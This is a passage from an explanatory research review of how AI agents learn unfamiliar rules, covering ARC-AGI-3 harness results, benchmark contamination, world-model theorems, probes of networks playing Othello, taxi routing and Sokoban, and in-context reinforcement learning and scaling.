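Lehmann and colleagues then used the best arrangement with newer models. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 both scored 100%. Claude Opus 5 needed 6,641 actions for the 183 levels, or about 36 per level, which is 39% of the human baseline. In every game, it did at least as well as the best recorded first attempt by a person. At list prices, the computation would have cost about $2,990, or 45 cents per action.

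### Why the studies seem to disagree

Schema's results suggest that an executable model is a large advantage, and Rodionov's suggest a small and unreliable one. Much of the disagreement goes away when the scores for the same language models stand side by side:

| Setup | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.6 Sol, extra-high | GPT-5.6 Sol, maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code or Codex alone | 45.4% | 57.4% | 62.3% |
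| Tycho without an executable model | 79.1% | | |
| Rodionov's text version | | 92.3% | 96.0% |
| Schema | 86.1% | 91.8% | 96.7% |
| Rodionov's verification version | | 99.0% | 98.8% |
| Tycho with a builder on request | 88.5% | | 100% |

Rodionov's text version runs inside Codex, yet at maximum effort it scores 34 points more than Codex does in Zeng and colleagues' experiment. Tycho without an executable model also scores 34 points more than Claude Code. The best system with an executable model scores higher still, by 9 points with Claude Opus 4.8 and 4 points with GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures come from different teams with different limits on actions and computation, so small gaps mean little, but those differences are unlikely to explain a gap of 34 points.

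The two successful setups that don't require a program both organise the agent's learning. Rodionov's harness has the agent write down the rules, explain each failure before it tries again and, when it is stuck, ask what it may have overlooked. Tycho keeps an orderly record of every turn and has the agent summarise each level before its conversation restarts. Most of Schema's lead over Claude Code and Codex may come from this kind of help rather than from the program itself.

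The text agents in these comparisons could also use code. Rodionov's could write a short script to search for a route without keeping it afterwards. The experiment measures the value of maintaining a program throughout the game, and an agent that writes temporary programs as needed may already get most of the benefit.

Schema also stops a plan as soon as a prediction fails, and removing this feature did the most damage in its ablation. Rodionov supplied a tool that does the same, but only in the verification version, and none of his prompts mentioned it. His other program-writing agents could therefore follow a wrong program for longer, as the agent in LS20 did with the empty station.

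The length of a game could also matter. Zeng and colleagues tested prose against programs on the ten longest games, where more rules and exceptions accumulate. They also let GPT-6 Astra explore MazeBench, a world of 256 connected rooms with 100 gems. After about 20,000 actions, Schema's program had 2,012 lines, while an agent that kept its rules in prose had 6,133 lines of notes. Schema had learned after some 2,600 actions that a player on ice slides until something stops it. Almost 25,000 actions later, in a new icy room, it added the layout to its program and found a 38-action route to the gem, and all its predictions along the way were correct. With Codex alone, GPT-6 Astra had collected 23 gems after 20,673 actions, compared with 30 for Schema. Each was run only once.

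### How unfamiliar were the games?

The ARC-AGI-3 results for Schema, Rodionov's agents and Tycho all come from the 25 public games, which are easier than the hidden ones. In the official test, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones. The designers of a harness can also study the public games, even if they write no solutions into it. Lehmann and colleagues developed Tycho on five of them. *ARC-AGI-3* calls evaluation on the public set "emphatically not a valid measure of progress towards AGI".

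Some of the language models may have seen the games in training. Rodionov warns of this because GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol came out after the games were public. He withheld the names of the benchmark and the games from his agents, but a model could still recognise a game by its screen. Earlier exposure is less likely for GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, because their training data end in February and January 2026 respectively, before the launch in March. However, the foundation had already released three games in a preview in 2025. Claude Opus 5's training data extend to May, after the launch.

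The semi-private games protect against memorised solutions, but a company can still train its model on many games of the same type. The foundation believes something like this happened with its two earlier benchmarks, by accident or on purpose. In one test, Google's Gemini 3 correctly translated numbers into the colours that those benchmarks use, although the prompt had mentioned neither the colours nor the benchmark. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra have the highest official scores on ARC-AGI-3, and they are the only two models in the table whose training data extend beyond the benchmark's launch. Their scores may partly reflect prior knowledge of how such games work.

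Relying on single runs is another weakness. In the strongest setting of Rodionov's main study, the verification agent scored 4.8% on the game R11L, though the same version scored between 48% and 100% in the three weaker settings. In a run he later discarded because the computer restarted, it spent 1,008 actions on a level that takes people 61. Averaging over 25 games only partly evens out such outliers. Lehmann and colleagues point out that an earlier Schema score, 98.98%, came from replaying some games with another model and keeping the better attempt. The 99.2% score with Claude Fable 5 used one model throughout.

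### Guessing the rule for a string of letters

DiG-bench, which Ruairidh Battleday and colleagues published in August 2026, also tests whether agents can discover hidden rules. It has 70 text games, 21 of them public, at seven levels of difficulty. The agent sees short strings of letters, numbers and symbols and types one character at a time. It has to work out both the rules and the goal with a limited number of steps and lives. At least one person solved each game on the first attempt.

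Claude Opus 5, which came out before DiG-bench, won 71.4% of the benchmark's games with a basic harness, according to results that Zeng and colleagues reproduce. It won 40% on the two hardest difficulty levels. GPT-5.5, the next best of the eight models, won 25.7% overall. Because the games didn't exist when Claude Opus 5 was trained, its large lead suggests that its jump on ARC-AGI-3 wasn't only due to practice on similar-looking grids.

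Zeng and colleagues tested Schema on the 21 public games with GPT-6 Astra. They ran each setting three times, which makes these results more dependable than those on ARC-AGI-3. The table gives the average number of games won:

| Reasoning effort | Basic harness | Schema |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | 8.7 | 19.3 |
| High | 15.0 | 19.7 |
| Maximum | 18.0 | 20.3 |

Schema helped most when the model reasoned least. In the main run at medium effort, it also reduced the number of lives lost from 96 to 34. Across all three settings, its cost per completed level was about 15% lower than the basic harness's. But the basic harness gives the model neither a program nor tools for organising what it has learned, so the comparison can't separate the program's effect from that of the tools. Comparing Schema with a version that uses organised notes instead of a program, like Rodionov's text agent, would be more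 informative.

One of the games shows how an agent can get to a rule in few trials. The agent may ask whether a string of the letters a, b, c and d satisfies a hidden rule, and these questions cost no lives. It then has to classify eight new strings and loses a life for every mistake. In one level, GPT-6 Astra with Schema asked about twelve strings:

| Rule in the program | Strings tested | Result |
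|---|---|---|
| None yet | a | accepted |
| Ends in a | b, c, d, ab, ba | all rejected, so "ba" contradicts the rule |
| Starts and ends in a | aa, aba, ac | all accepted, so "ac" contradicts the rule |
| More a's than b's | baa, abba, cad | accepted, rejected, accepted, as predicted |

The agent then classified all eight strings correctly. The run with Schema completed all eight levels of this game and lost one life. The model got stuck at the third, fourth or fifth level when it played at the same effort without Schema.

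Twelve answers didn't prove the rule, because "contains an a, and the numbers of a's and b's differ" also fits them all. With that rule, the agent would have accepted "dbdacb", which has one a and two b's, and lost a life when that string came up in the quiz. The agent had settled on the simpler rule, which was right. Asking about "bba" would have distinguished the two rules without risking a life.

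## Do networks trained without a world model build one anyway?

The programs and notes that agents kept while playing ARC-AGI-3 are explicit world models that anyone can read and check. A model-free learner such as DQN keeps no such record, so any information it has about how the environment works is stored in its weights. But an agent may need that information to act well. If so, training a network only to act would give it an implicit world model without anyone having to design one.

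### Reading a model from an agent's choices

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that an agent must learn a world model if it can achieve a wide enough range of goals. They assume an environment with a finite number of states and at least two actions, in which the agent can get from any state to any other and the transition probabilities never change. They also assume that the agent sees the complete state and doesn't choose actions at random. A goal is a series of sub-goals to achieve in order, or a choice between several such series. For example, a maintenance robot could achieve its goal either by repairing a machine step by step or by finding an engineer and raising the alarm. The depth of a goal, n, is the number of sub-goals in its longest series.

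The agent doesn't have to be perfect. For every goal of depth n or less, it must meet a regret bound:

P(the agent succeeds) ≥ (1 − δ) · P(the best possible agent succeeds)

The number δ is the failure rate. If δ is 0.1 and the best possible agent would achieve a goal half the time, this agent must achieve it at least 45% of the time.

Let P be the probability that a certain action in a certain state leads to a certain next state. According to the theorem, an examiner who sets the agent goals and watches its actions can estimate P with an error of at most

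√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The examiner does this by offering the agent a choice between two goals. Suppose that pushing the hotel shower's lever left from the middle brings hot water with probability 0.7. The examiner asks the guest to make this push ten times and to choose one of two targets beforehand: hot water at most r times, or hot water more than r times. The guest's first action signals the choice. The chances of success are:

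| r | At most r times | More than r times |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15% | 85% |
| 6 | 35% | 65% |
| 7 | 62% | 38% |
| 8 | 85% | 15% |

As r rises, an ideal agent switches from "more than" to "at most" at r = 7, from which the examiner can infer that P is about 0.7. An agent with a failure rate of 0.5 only needs a target with at least half the best possible chance of success, so it might pick either target when r is 6 or 7. When r is 5 or 8, the worse target falls short of that requirement, so the examiner can still place P in roughly the right region. By repeating the procedure for every state, action and result, the examiner can build a model of the whole environment without looking inside the agent.

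Ten pushes make a goal of depth 21, because each push involves two sub-goals (getting to the starting position and getting the required result), and the signal adds one more. The table gives the largest possible error for P = 0.5:

| Goal depth | Failure rate 0.1 | Failure rate 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 21 | 0.17 | 0.50 |
| 101 | 0.07 | 0.22 |
| 401 | 0.04 | 0.11 |

Making the goals about four times as long halves the error bound. Even an agent with a tenth of the best possible chance of success must therefore know the environment well if it maintains that success rate over very long goals. But it can still be ignorant of rare events. If P is 0.001, the error bound for depth 101 and a failure rate of 0.1 is almost 0.005, nearly five times P.

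Goals that must come true on the next step are an exception. Richens and colleagues prove that if an agent is optimal only for these goals, its choices reveal nothing about the size of P. A guest who wants hot water immediately only has to know which push is more likely to bring it, and will push left whether the chances are 70% for left and 60% for right, or 99% and 1%.

### How much the theorem asks for, and how little it says about learning

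The theorem requires a regret bound for every goal, which is a demanding condition. Richens and colleagues trained agents on random exploration of an environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee did not apply to any of the agents. The examiner's procedure still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, which shrank as the agents mastered longer goals. The condition may therefore be stricter than necessary, at least in an environment this small.

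*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theoretical result that general agents contain world models to agents that choose partly at random and environments that they can't fully observe. The extended result also holds for agents that can handle only a much smaller set of goals, each a choice between two series.

Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, doubt that a bound for all goals is the right starting point. They prove that any imperfect agent will exceed any given failure rate below 1 on some sufficiently long goal. Their proof covers only agents that decide from the current state and the goal, without remembering which sub-goals they have completed, which is a serious handicap for a goal like "hot water at most seven times in ten". Their alternative seems sensible, though. They test the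 agent on goals that depend on a single transition, and good results there guarantee that the agent's model of that transition is accurate. Such tests could show that an agent that shops online models the login page well and the rest of the site badly. The procedure needs the true probability as an input, so it can check only transitions whose probabilities the examiner already knows.

Richens and colleagues state that their theorem proves a model exists in the agent's policy but does not show whether the agent plans with it. For example, an agent could choose its actions from an enormous table that lists the right action for every goal and history. The examiner could extract all the probabilities from this table, although looking up an entry involves no prediction or comparison of plans. Such an agent may have no way to run a rollout.

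The theorem also applies to the finished agent, regardless of how it learned. It applies equally to a guest who has taken a million showers and one who has taken three, if they now make the same choices. Richens and colleagues conclude that there is no model-free path to general agents, and that this removes a key reason for avoiding explicit models. They are right that every learner needs the information. But the theorem doesn't compare how many trials different learners need to acquire it, which is what matters for sample efficiency.

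### A board and a street map

Researchers can also look for a model inside the network. They usually use a probe, a small classifier trained to predict some fact about the environment from the network's activations (the numbers it computes on the way to its output). If the probe succeeds, the activations contain information about that fact.

This line of work began with *Emergent World Representations* (2022), which trained a GPT-style network on transcripts of the board game Othello. The network received only lists of moves, without the rules or a picture of the board, and learned to predict legal next moves. Probes could still read the positions of the discs from its activations. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) repeated the experiment with seven language models and concluded that all of them had learned the layout of the board. The original network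 also shows that a network can have a world model without planning. As *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) points out, its training games consisted of random legal moves, so predicting them did not require learning how to win.

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) argue in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* that when a network makes mostly legal moves, this is weak evidence that it has a good world model. In their example, players drop discs into seven columns, each holding 1,000 discs, until all are full. A program that picks columns at random, without using any information about the board, makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

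To test for more than this, they trained networks on taxi rides through Manhattan, whose map has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each network received the start, the destination and the turns so far, and predicted the next turn. Nearly 100% of its predictions were legal, and it could often find the shortest route. Vafa and colleagues then checked two things that follow from having a correct map:

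- **Compression:** if two routes end at the same intersection, the network should accept the same continuations after both.
- **Distinction:** if two routes end at different intersections, it should accept the continuations that are possible from one and not from the other.

Vafa and colleagues concluded that the networks were very far from having recovered the real street map. The map they reconstructed from the networks' predicted turns contained streets with impossible orientations and flyovers above other streets. The networks also became much worse at finding routes when the researchers forced them to make detours.

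Later researchers have questioned whether this failure is inevitable and what it means. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) reports that a network trained on the same taxi data with a different objective learned a more consistent map. That network passed the compression test in 71% of cases, the highest rate among the four objectives compared.

In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) examined the activations of the network that had learned from random rides and found a good map. For 99.6% of the intersections, the activations revealed the taxi's location at least 90% of the time. To test whether the network also represented how the streets connect, they inserted the activation pattern for one intersection, gave the network a move, and noted which intersection's pattern grew most. The correct intersection's pattern grew most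 for 77% of the streets and was among the top five for 93%.

The network also has what Beckmann and colleagues call a goal compass, a pattern that encodes the direction of the destination. When they removed it, the taxi still made legal turns but seldom reached distant destinations. The map is therefore separate from the part of the network that uses it to reach a destination.

The mistakes come from losing track of the taxi's position. The patterns for thousands of intersections overlap in a small part of the network's memory. If the signal for the current position becomes weak, the pattern for another intersection can take over, and the network makes a turn that would be legal there. This happens mostly when the taxi has already made 60 or more moves and is still at least 20 from its destination, a situation that detours lead to but that almost never occurred in training. When Beckmann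 and colleagues strengthened the correct signal or removed the noise, most of the illegal turns they targeted became much less likely.

They also explain the poor result on the compression test. In all 146 pairs of routes they examined, including the 94 that failed the test, the activations gave the correct shared intersection after both routes. The errors in those 94 pairs arose later, when the network continued the routes.

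This is convincing evidence that a network can contain a good map and still produce the nonsensical one that Vafa and colleagues reconstructed. But the evidence comes from only one of their networks, and those that learned from shortest routes may be different. Richens and colleagues raise a more general problem with probes. Researchers fit them using the true answers, so it can be unclear how much of the model is in the network and how much is in the probe. Beckmann and colleagues partly address this by changing the activations and observing what the taxi does.

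A map that an agent can't use reliably off the usual routes is of limited value for learning from few trials. Exploring mostly puts the agent in situations unlike its training, where the taxi network loses track of its location.

### Plans inside a Sokoban player

In Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets, it helps to look ahead because boxes can't be pulled, and one careless push into a corner can make the level unsolvable. Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, tested whether a network could learn to look ahead without a world model or a search procedure. Their recurrent network has a memory laid out as a grid, like the board, and runs through its three layers three times before each move. It started with no knowledge of the game and learned by ordinary model-free reinforcement learning.

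The table compares its share of solved test levels with those of a ResNet, a standard image network, and of I2A, whose design includes simulated rollouts:

| Network | After 20 million steps | After 1 billion steps |
|---|---|---|
| Guez and colleagues' recurrent network | 80% | 99% |
| ResNet | 14% | 96% |
| I2A | 21% | 84% |

Guez and colleagues looked for behaviour one would expect from a planner. Their network had trained on levels with four boxes, but its success rate fell by only 3.5% on levels with seven. It also solved about 5% more of the medium-difficulty levels when they made the player stand still for up to ten steps at the start, which gave the network more computation but no new information. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024), which closely follows the same set-up, found that this benefit appears within the first 70 million training steps. With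 further training, the benefit grew on hard levels and shrank on medium ones, perhaps because the network no longer needed the extra computation there.

The network learned faster than its competitors but still needed a lot of practice. Each attempt at a level lasts at most 120 steps, so 20 million steps amount to at least 167,000 attempts, and a billion steps to more than eight million attempts.

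Behaviour like this could also come from a large collection of clever habits. To find out, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, examined a network of the same type after 250 million steps of training. They define planning as forming possible sequences of future actions, evaluating them by predicting their consequences, and acting accordingly. Their investigation had three steps:

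1. **Find the plan.** They trained one probe to predict, for each square, from which direction the player would next enter it, and another to predict in which direction the player would next push a box off it. Either probe could also answer "never". Each used only the 32 numbers that a layer of the network's memory holds for that square, and both did far better than probes that saw the board itself.
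2. **Watch it develop.** Put together, the predictions for all squares form routes for the player and the boxes. These routes grow forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, several at a time. In some levels, the network first forms a short route that turns out to be blocked and then replaces it with a longer one. When the player had to stand still for five steps, the routes became better predictions of what it went on to do.
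3. **Change it.** They built levels with a short and a long route and altered the network's memory to favour the long one. On the short route, they added the pattern for "never". At the start of the long route, they added the pattern for the required direction.

The last step is the most important, because a probe alone can't show that the network uses what the probe finds. An intervention counted as a success only if the network solved the level by the long route. As a control, Bush and colleagues added random patterns of similar strength:

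| Layer changed | Player's route | Random control | Box's route | Random control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 34% | 56% | 32% |
| 2 | 90% | 30% | 73% | 31% |
| 3 | 99% | 28% | 81% | 4% |

These results leave little doubt that the network forms routes in advance and follows them. Bush and colleagues also compared versions of the network from the first 50 million steps of training. The versions whose plans were easier to read tended to gain more from extra thinking time.

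The evidence that the network evaluates its plans is weaker, because it consists mainly of individual levels in which a planned route changes after running into an obstacle. It is also unclear how complete the network's world model is. The probes reveal the network's planned moves and where it predicts the boxes will go, but a full simulator would also have to predict the results of moves the network does not plan to make.

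### When reward alone teaches an agent to think

The Sokoban network's designers fixed the amount of computation before each move. A reasoning model can instead write a long chain of intermediate steps or answer at once, but the steps themselves earn no reward. Hanna and Corrado (2025), in *When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?*, work out when ordinary reinforcement learning will favour such steps.

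They divide an agent's actions into two kinds. Environment actions work as usual. Thought actions earn no reward and leave the environment unchanged, but they change an internal thought state, which in a language model is the reasoning it has written so far. The agent's policy depends on both the environment and the thought state, so a thought can switch the agent from one way of behaving to another. They assume that rewards are never negative, because otherwise the agent could put off a penalty by thinking forever.

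Under these assumptions, an optimal policy never thinks, so thinking is useful only to an agent that isn't yet optimal. If a chain of thoughts ends in a good action, the agent could take that action immediately and get the reward sooner.

Hanna and Corrado illustrate this with a corridor that has a reward at the right end. The agent walks left in one thought state and right in the other. Each step of delay reduces the value of the reward by a tenth. Suppose that from some cell, walking right is worth 0.6 and walking left is worth nothing. Thinking, which here means switching thought states, takes one step, so switching and then walking right is worth 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54. The agent therefore first learns to think when it is in the state that walks left. Later it learns to walk right in either thought state, and it stops thinking because walking right immediately is worth the full 0.6.

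Learning selects a thought only if the agent already behaves better in the thought state that follows, by enough to outweigh the delay. If the agent had walked left in both thought states, it would have had no reason to switch.

The agent must also have the thought often enough to discover its benefit. Suppose its usual behaviour reaches the goal in at least 1% of attempts, and the behaviour triggered by the thought reaches it in at least 20%. Under Hanna and Corrado's condition, thinking makes the reward easier to find if the probability of the thought times 20% exceeds 1%, so the agent must have the thought more than 5% of the time.

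Hanna and Corrado tested whether language models meet the first condition by having 11 models add five four-digit numbers. Without intermediate steps, no model got more than 7.2% right. When the prompt included the running totals, the models got between 28.5% and 96.1% right. Hanna and Corrado had written these totals, so the model only had to do the last addition. The test therefore shows that the right thoughts would help, but not that a model would produce them often enough to learn from.

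In another experiment, a network first learned by imitation to go to the lower right corner of a small grid after the signal A and to the upper left after B. It then had to visit both corners in order, with a reward only at the end. Versions of the network that could give themselves the signals learned this much faster than versions that couldn't. After training, one of the faster learners output A, walked to the lower right, output B and walked to the upper left. Networks that started from scratch never learned the task, whether or not they could give themselves the signals.

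The signals A and B made learning faster by activating skills the network already had, without predicting anything about the grid. So thinking that develops from reward alone need not be simulation. A reasoning model may learn to simulate an environment in its reasoning, but on this account only if earlier training already lets it simulate usefully at least occasionally. Otherwise, reward will reinforce whatever other kind of thought helps.

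### Before the first push

Each new Sokoban level arranges its walls and boxes differently, and the network can often solve it on the first attempt by planning. But the rules are the same ones it practised for hundreds of millions of steps. If the player could pull boxes as well as push them, the network would need a new model of what a move does. Bush and colleagues tested boards with extra boxes and with walls that appeared or vanished. These changes required a new plan, but the rule for pushing stayed the same. They consider it an open question whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

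The theorem of Richens and colleagues implies that no agent can have an accurate model of every new environment from the start. Suppose two showers look the same, but pushing the lever left brings hot water 70% of the time in one and 30% of the time in the other. Before the first push, a guest can't tell them apart and must make the same choice in both. The examiner offers ten pushes and asks the guest to aim for hot water either "at most five times" or "more than five times". "At most five" has a 15% chance of success in the first shower, where the other target has an 85% chance. "More than five" has a 5% chance in the second, where the other target has a 95% chance. Either choice therefore falls far short of the best possible chance in one of the showers. To do well in both, the guest would have to try the lever first or already know something about this hotel's showers.

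How much an agent learns from those first pushes depends on what it assumes when it generalises from them. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) proposes a way to measure these assumptions in a foundation model, a large network trained for later use on many tasks. Researchers repeatedly fit the network to small artificial datasets and examine how it extends each one to new cases. For example, if a network trained on taxi routes had learned the map of Manhattan, and a few rides then taught it that a certain intersection counts as "expensive", it should apply that label to every other route that ends there.

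That would show that a network can use its old model to learn a new fact about a familiar city. A network placed in a new city also has to learn the streets, just as an agent in an ARC-AGI-3 game has to learn the rules.

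## Would larger networks acquire this reasoning without a new architecture?

Some researchers expect networks to get better at learning unfamiliar rules as they grow. Others think this will take a new architecture, but they don't all mean the same thing by "architecture".

Strictly speaking, a network's architecture is its wiring, meaning how many layers it has and which numbers feed into which. Nearly all large language models use the Transformer, a design from 2017. Its central mechanism, attention, lets the network draw directly on any earlier part of its input. Training sets the weights, and a developer can change what the network is trained on or rewarded for without changing the wiring. A developer can also keep the weights fixed and change the program around the network. The ARC-AGI-3 harnesses greatly raised the scores of unchanged models this way, so the harder questions concern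 the wiring and the training.

### Learning to learn from varied text

The writer Gwern Branwen made a well-known case for larger networks in *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), a response to GPT-3. This OpenAI language model had 175 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), 117 times as many as GPT-2. OpenAI had trained it only to predict the next word of internet text, yet it could learn a new task, such as unscrambling anagrams, from a few examples in its prompt. Nobody had designed the network to learn this way, and its architecture was already two years old.

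Addition illustrates Branwen's explanation. A network can complete "5 + 3 =" by memorising the sum, which is the quickest thing to learn and works well on a small amount of text. But there are 81 million pairs of four-digit numbers, and storing all their sums takes far more room than storing a procedure for adding. With enough varied text, training eventually favours the procedure. Similarly, if the text contains many slightly different tasks, a general method for working out a task from examples should work better than a separate solution for each. Branwen suspects that GPT-2 was too small to find such a method, or hadn't trained for long enough on enough data.

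The scaling hypothesis extends this to intelligence as a whole. On this view, intelligence comes from simple units and learning rules applied to diverse experience on a huge scale. The diversity matters as much as the size. In one of Branwen's examples, agents trained on hundreds of levels of a video game learned those levels individually and got worse at others, while agents trained on thousands began to solve levels they had never seen.

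### Fast learning with fixed weights

*RL²* (2016) shows how a recurrent network, which has a memory, can learn to learn from reward. Suppose such a network trains on the showers of thousands of hotels. In half of them, pushing the lever left brings hot water, and in the other half pushing it right does. The network spends five mornings in each hotel, pushes the lever once each morning and earns a reward of 1 for hot water. It keeps its memory between mornings but starts each new hotel with an empty one.

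A network that always pushes left gets hot water on 2.5 of the five mornings on average. One that remembers the first result and acts on it gets 4.5, because it has an even chance on the first morning and is right on the other four. Ordinary reinforcement learning therefore adjusts the weights until the network stores the first result and uses it to choose later pushes. After that, the weights can stay fixed, and the network needs only one trial to learn the lever in a new hotel.

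As the survey *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, the slow learning happens in the weights and the fast learning in the activations. Training maximises the total reward over all the mornings, so it also encourages the network to explore early. The network doesn't have to simulate anything, because it would earn 4.5 whether its memory held a fact about the environment ("left is cold here") or just an instruction ("push right").

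This is called in-context reinforcement learning, and there is a second way to produce it. *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation* (2022) records the whole learning histories of ordinary reinforcement learning programs on many separate tasks, then trains a Transformer to predict the next action in these histories. The programs improve over time, so to predict them well, the Transformer has to choose slightly better actions than the program has taken so far. In a new task, it keeps improving with its weights fixed, and it needs less data than the programs it imitated. *Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) contrasts this method, which copies an existing learning algorithm, with training for reward across many environments, which leads a network to discover its own.

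Branwen quotes the DeepMind researcher Matthew Botvinick, who thought the effect was inevitable in any system that has a memory shaped by reinforcement learning and is trained on a series of related tasks.

### AdA and the effect of size

DeepMind tested this on a large scale with its Adaptive Agent, AdA (*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, 2023). AdA plays in a simulated 3D world where objects react when they come near each other. For example, a yellow sphere and a black cube might both vanish and a purple cube appear. These rules are often hidden from AdA, so it has to find them by experiment, and a wrong combination can destroy an object it needs. Each trial lasts 10 to 40 seconds, then the world resets but AdA keeps its memory.

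The main version of AdA trained for 100 billion steps on tasks from a pool of 25 billion. At 7.5 steps per second, that is about 420 years of play. With its weights fixed, it then improved over successive trials on more than 80% of a set of new tasks. On 30 tasks the team had designed by hand, it improved about as quickly as human players. Thirteen trials take less than nine minutes. How quickly AdA learned still depended on what it had practised. It failed a task that people could solve, in which one object has to be used as a tool to move another. That situation rarely arises in its training world.

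The team varied the ingredients in separate experiments:

| Change | Effect |
|---|---|
| Larger Transformer (from 6 million to 265 million parameters) | higher scores, above all after several trials and on the hardest tasks |
| Plain recurrent network instead of a Transformer | no real adaptation |
| Recurrent network with attention | most of the Transformer's performance |
| 200 million training tasks instead of 25 billion | lower scores, with a bigger loss for the larger network |
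| Training tasks drawn at random instead of matched to the agent's ability | much lower scores |
| Largest network trained without a smaller one as its teacher | worse than a network with 23 million parameters |

The first row supports the scaling hypothesis. Increasing AdA's size helped more on later trials than on the first, so the larger networks were also better at learning from earlier trials. If size had only added prior knowledge, it should have helped about equally on all trials. But the largest network was useless without the right training, and the team notes that it may not be the best choice when computation is taken into account.

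The recurrent network is a problem for Botvinick's claim. It had a memory, was trained by reinforcement learning on related tasks, and was the same total size as the Transformer, but it still didn't learn to adapt. So the architecture can determine whether learning to learn appears, although the one that worked here already existed. AdA also learned to predict rewards, values and its own choices up to four steps ahead, much as MuZero does, so the experiment doesn't show what training without such a predictive model would have achieved.

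### What the newest agents still lack

In *Vintix II*, Polubarov, Lyubaykin and colleagues (2026) applied in-context reinforcement learning to more varied work. They trained a Transformer with 928 million parameters on 209 tasks from ten domains, including robot control, driving and heating buildings, and kept back 46 tasks for testing. With up to 2,500 recorded steps from an expert in its context, the model reached between 78% and 102% of the expert's score in four of the domains. In eight of the ten domains, it did about as well with an empty context as with the recordings. The model may have worked out the tasks for itself, which would be impressive, or many of them may have been so similar to its training tasks that it needed little information.

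In the other two domains, which involve robot arms and hands, the model did worse without recordings. Polubarov and colleagues conclude that such models are good at using what they know but still limited at exploring, which an agent in an unfamiliar environment has to do. Their model can't work in an entirely new domain, because each group of tasks with the same kinds of observation and action has its own input and output networks, and a new kind of robot would have none. A language model avoids this problem wherever text can describe the observations and actions. *Convergence and Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Chain of Thought* (2026) notes that researchers have observed in-context reinforcement learning in language models too.

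Some weaknesses call for different training rather than a different architecture. For example, an agent that learns by imitating recorded play depends on the quality of that play. *From Weak Data to Strong Policy* (2026) keeps the Transformer but reduces this dependence by training it to estimate the value of actions from the rewards in its context.

*Reinforcement Learning Foundation Models Should Already Be A Thing* (2026) cites a proof that Transformers can carry out near-optimal reinforcement learning algorithms in context. It argues that the field lacks a collection of training environments that would prepare a network for arbitrary new ones. It also identifies a problem with the architecture, which is that the computation needed for attention grows with the square of the context length, so ten times as much experience takes a hundred times as much computation. If a system cuts the oldest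 part of its context to save computation, it loses its early exploration, which contains the most information about the environment. *Vintix II* does this when its context is full. A program can reduce the problem by keeping notes, as Schema and Rodionov's text agents did.

### What an infinitely large network would save

AdA's results show that a larger network can get more out of each new trial. They don't show how much less experience it needs in order to become that good. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel considers this for language models and concludes that size helps only modestly. He relies on the Chinchilla scaling law, which DeepMind researchers fitted to the results of many training runs in 2022:

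L = E + A / N^0.34 + B / D^0.28

In the formula L = E + A/N^0.34 + B/D^0.28, the loss L measures how badly a model predicts text, N is its number of parameters, D is the number of tokens it trains on, and E, A and B are constants. A larger network shrinks only the second term. If developers divide their computing power between N and D to minimize the loss, the second term is 0.82 times as large as the third (0.28/0.34). An infinitely large network would remove the second term, so the third could grow to 1.82 times its size without raising the loss. Developers could then reduce D by a factor of about 8.5 (1.82^(1/0.28)). Patel gives the factor as roughly ten.

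A more realistic case is a network with one parameter for every synapse in the human brain. By Patel's figures, it would have about 20 times as many parameters as a leading model, and the same formula gives a saving of about 4.5 times.

Patel's calculation assumes that developers divide the budget in the best way, but they often train a smaller model on more text because it is cheaper to run. If the second term were three times as large as the third, an infinite network would need about 140 times less text. Patel thinks people are thousands to millions of times more efficient, so even this would fall short. The law also applies only to networks of one general design that train to predict text. It is good evidence that enlarging those networks won't let them learn from as little text as a person does, but it doesn't cover how many actions a trained model needs in a new game.

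### When the same networks began to reason

ARC-AGI-1, a benchmark from 2019, provides evidence that size alone was not enough. Each puzzle gives a few examples of how one coloured grid turns into another, and the solver must apply the same rule to a new grid, which takes people about 30 seconds. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, developers improved language models on other benchmarks for years by adding data and computation, but made little progress on ARC-AGI-1 that way. Base models from March 2026, which answer without reasoning first, still do poorly on it. The breakthrough came with o1 and o3, OpenAI's first reasoning models.

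The foundation infers that base models can only memorise patterns and interpolate between them. This seems too strong, since GPT-3 could already learn simple tasks from its prompt. The results show that the model sizes developers have tried were not enough to solve these puzzles.

The philosopher Toby Ord, in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), describes how companies made the change by giving a pre-trained language model large amounts of reinforcement learning. This training changes the network's weights but not its architecture. It also changes how people use the network. A Transformer passes its input through a fixed number of layers for each new token, which limits how much it can compute before it produces that token. If it writes down an intermediate result, it can use that result as input for another pass through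 all its layers. A long chain of reasoning repeats this thousands of times, so the whole system can do things that the same network can't do in a single pass.

Small networks have also benefited from changes in training. In a 2024 competition, a system that continued training during the test scored 53.5% on ARC-AGI-1's private puzzles. The winner of the 2025 competition used similar methods on the harder ARC-AGI-2 and scored 24% with a 4-billion-parameter network.

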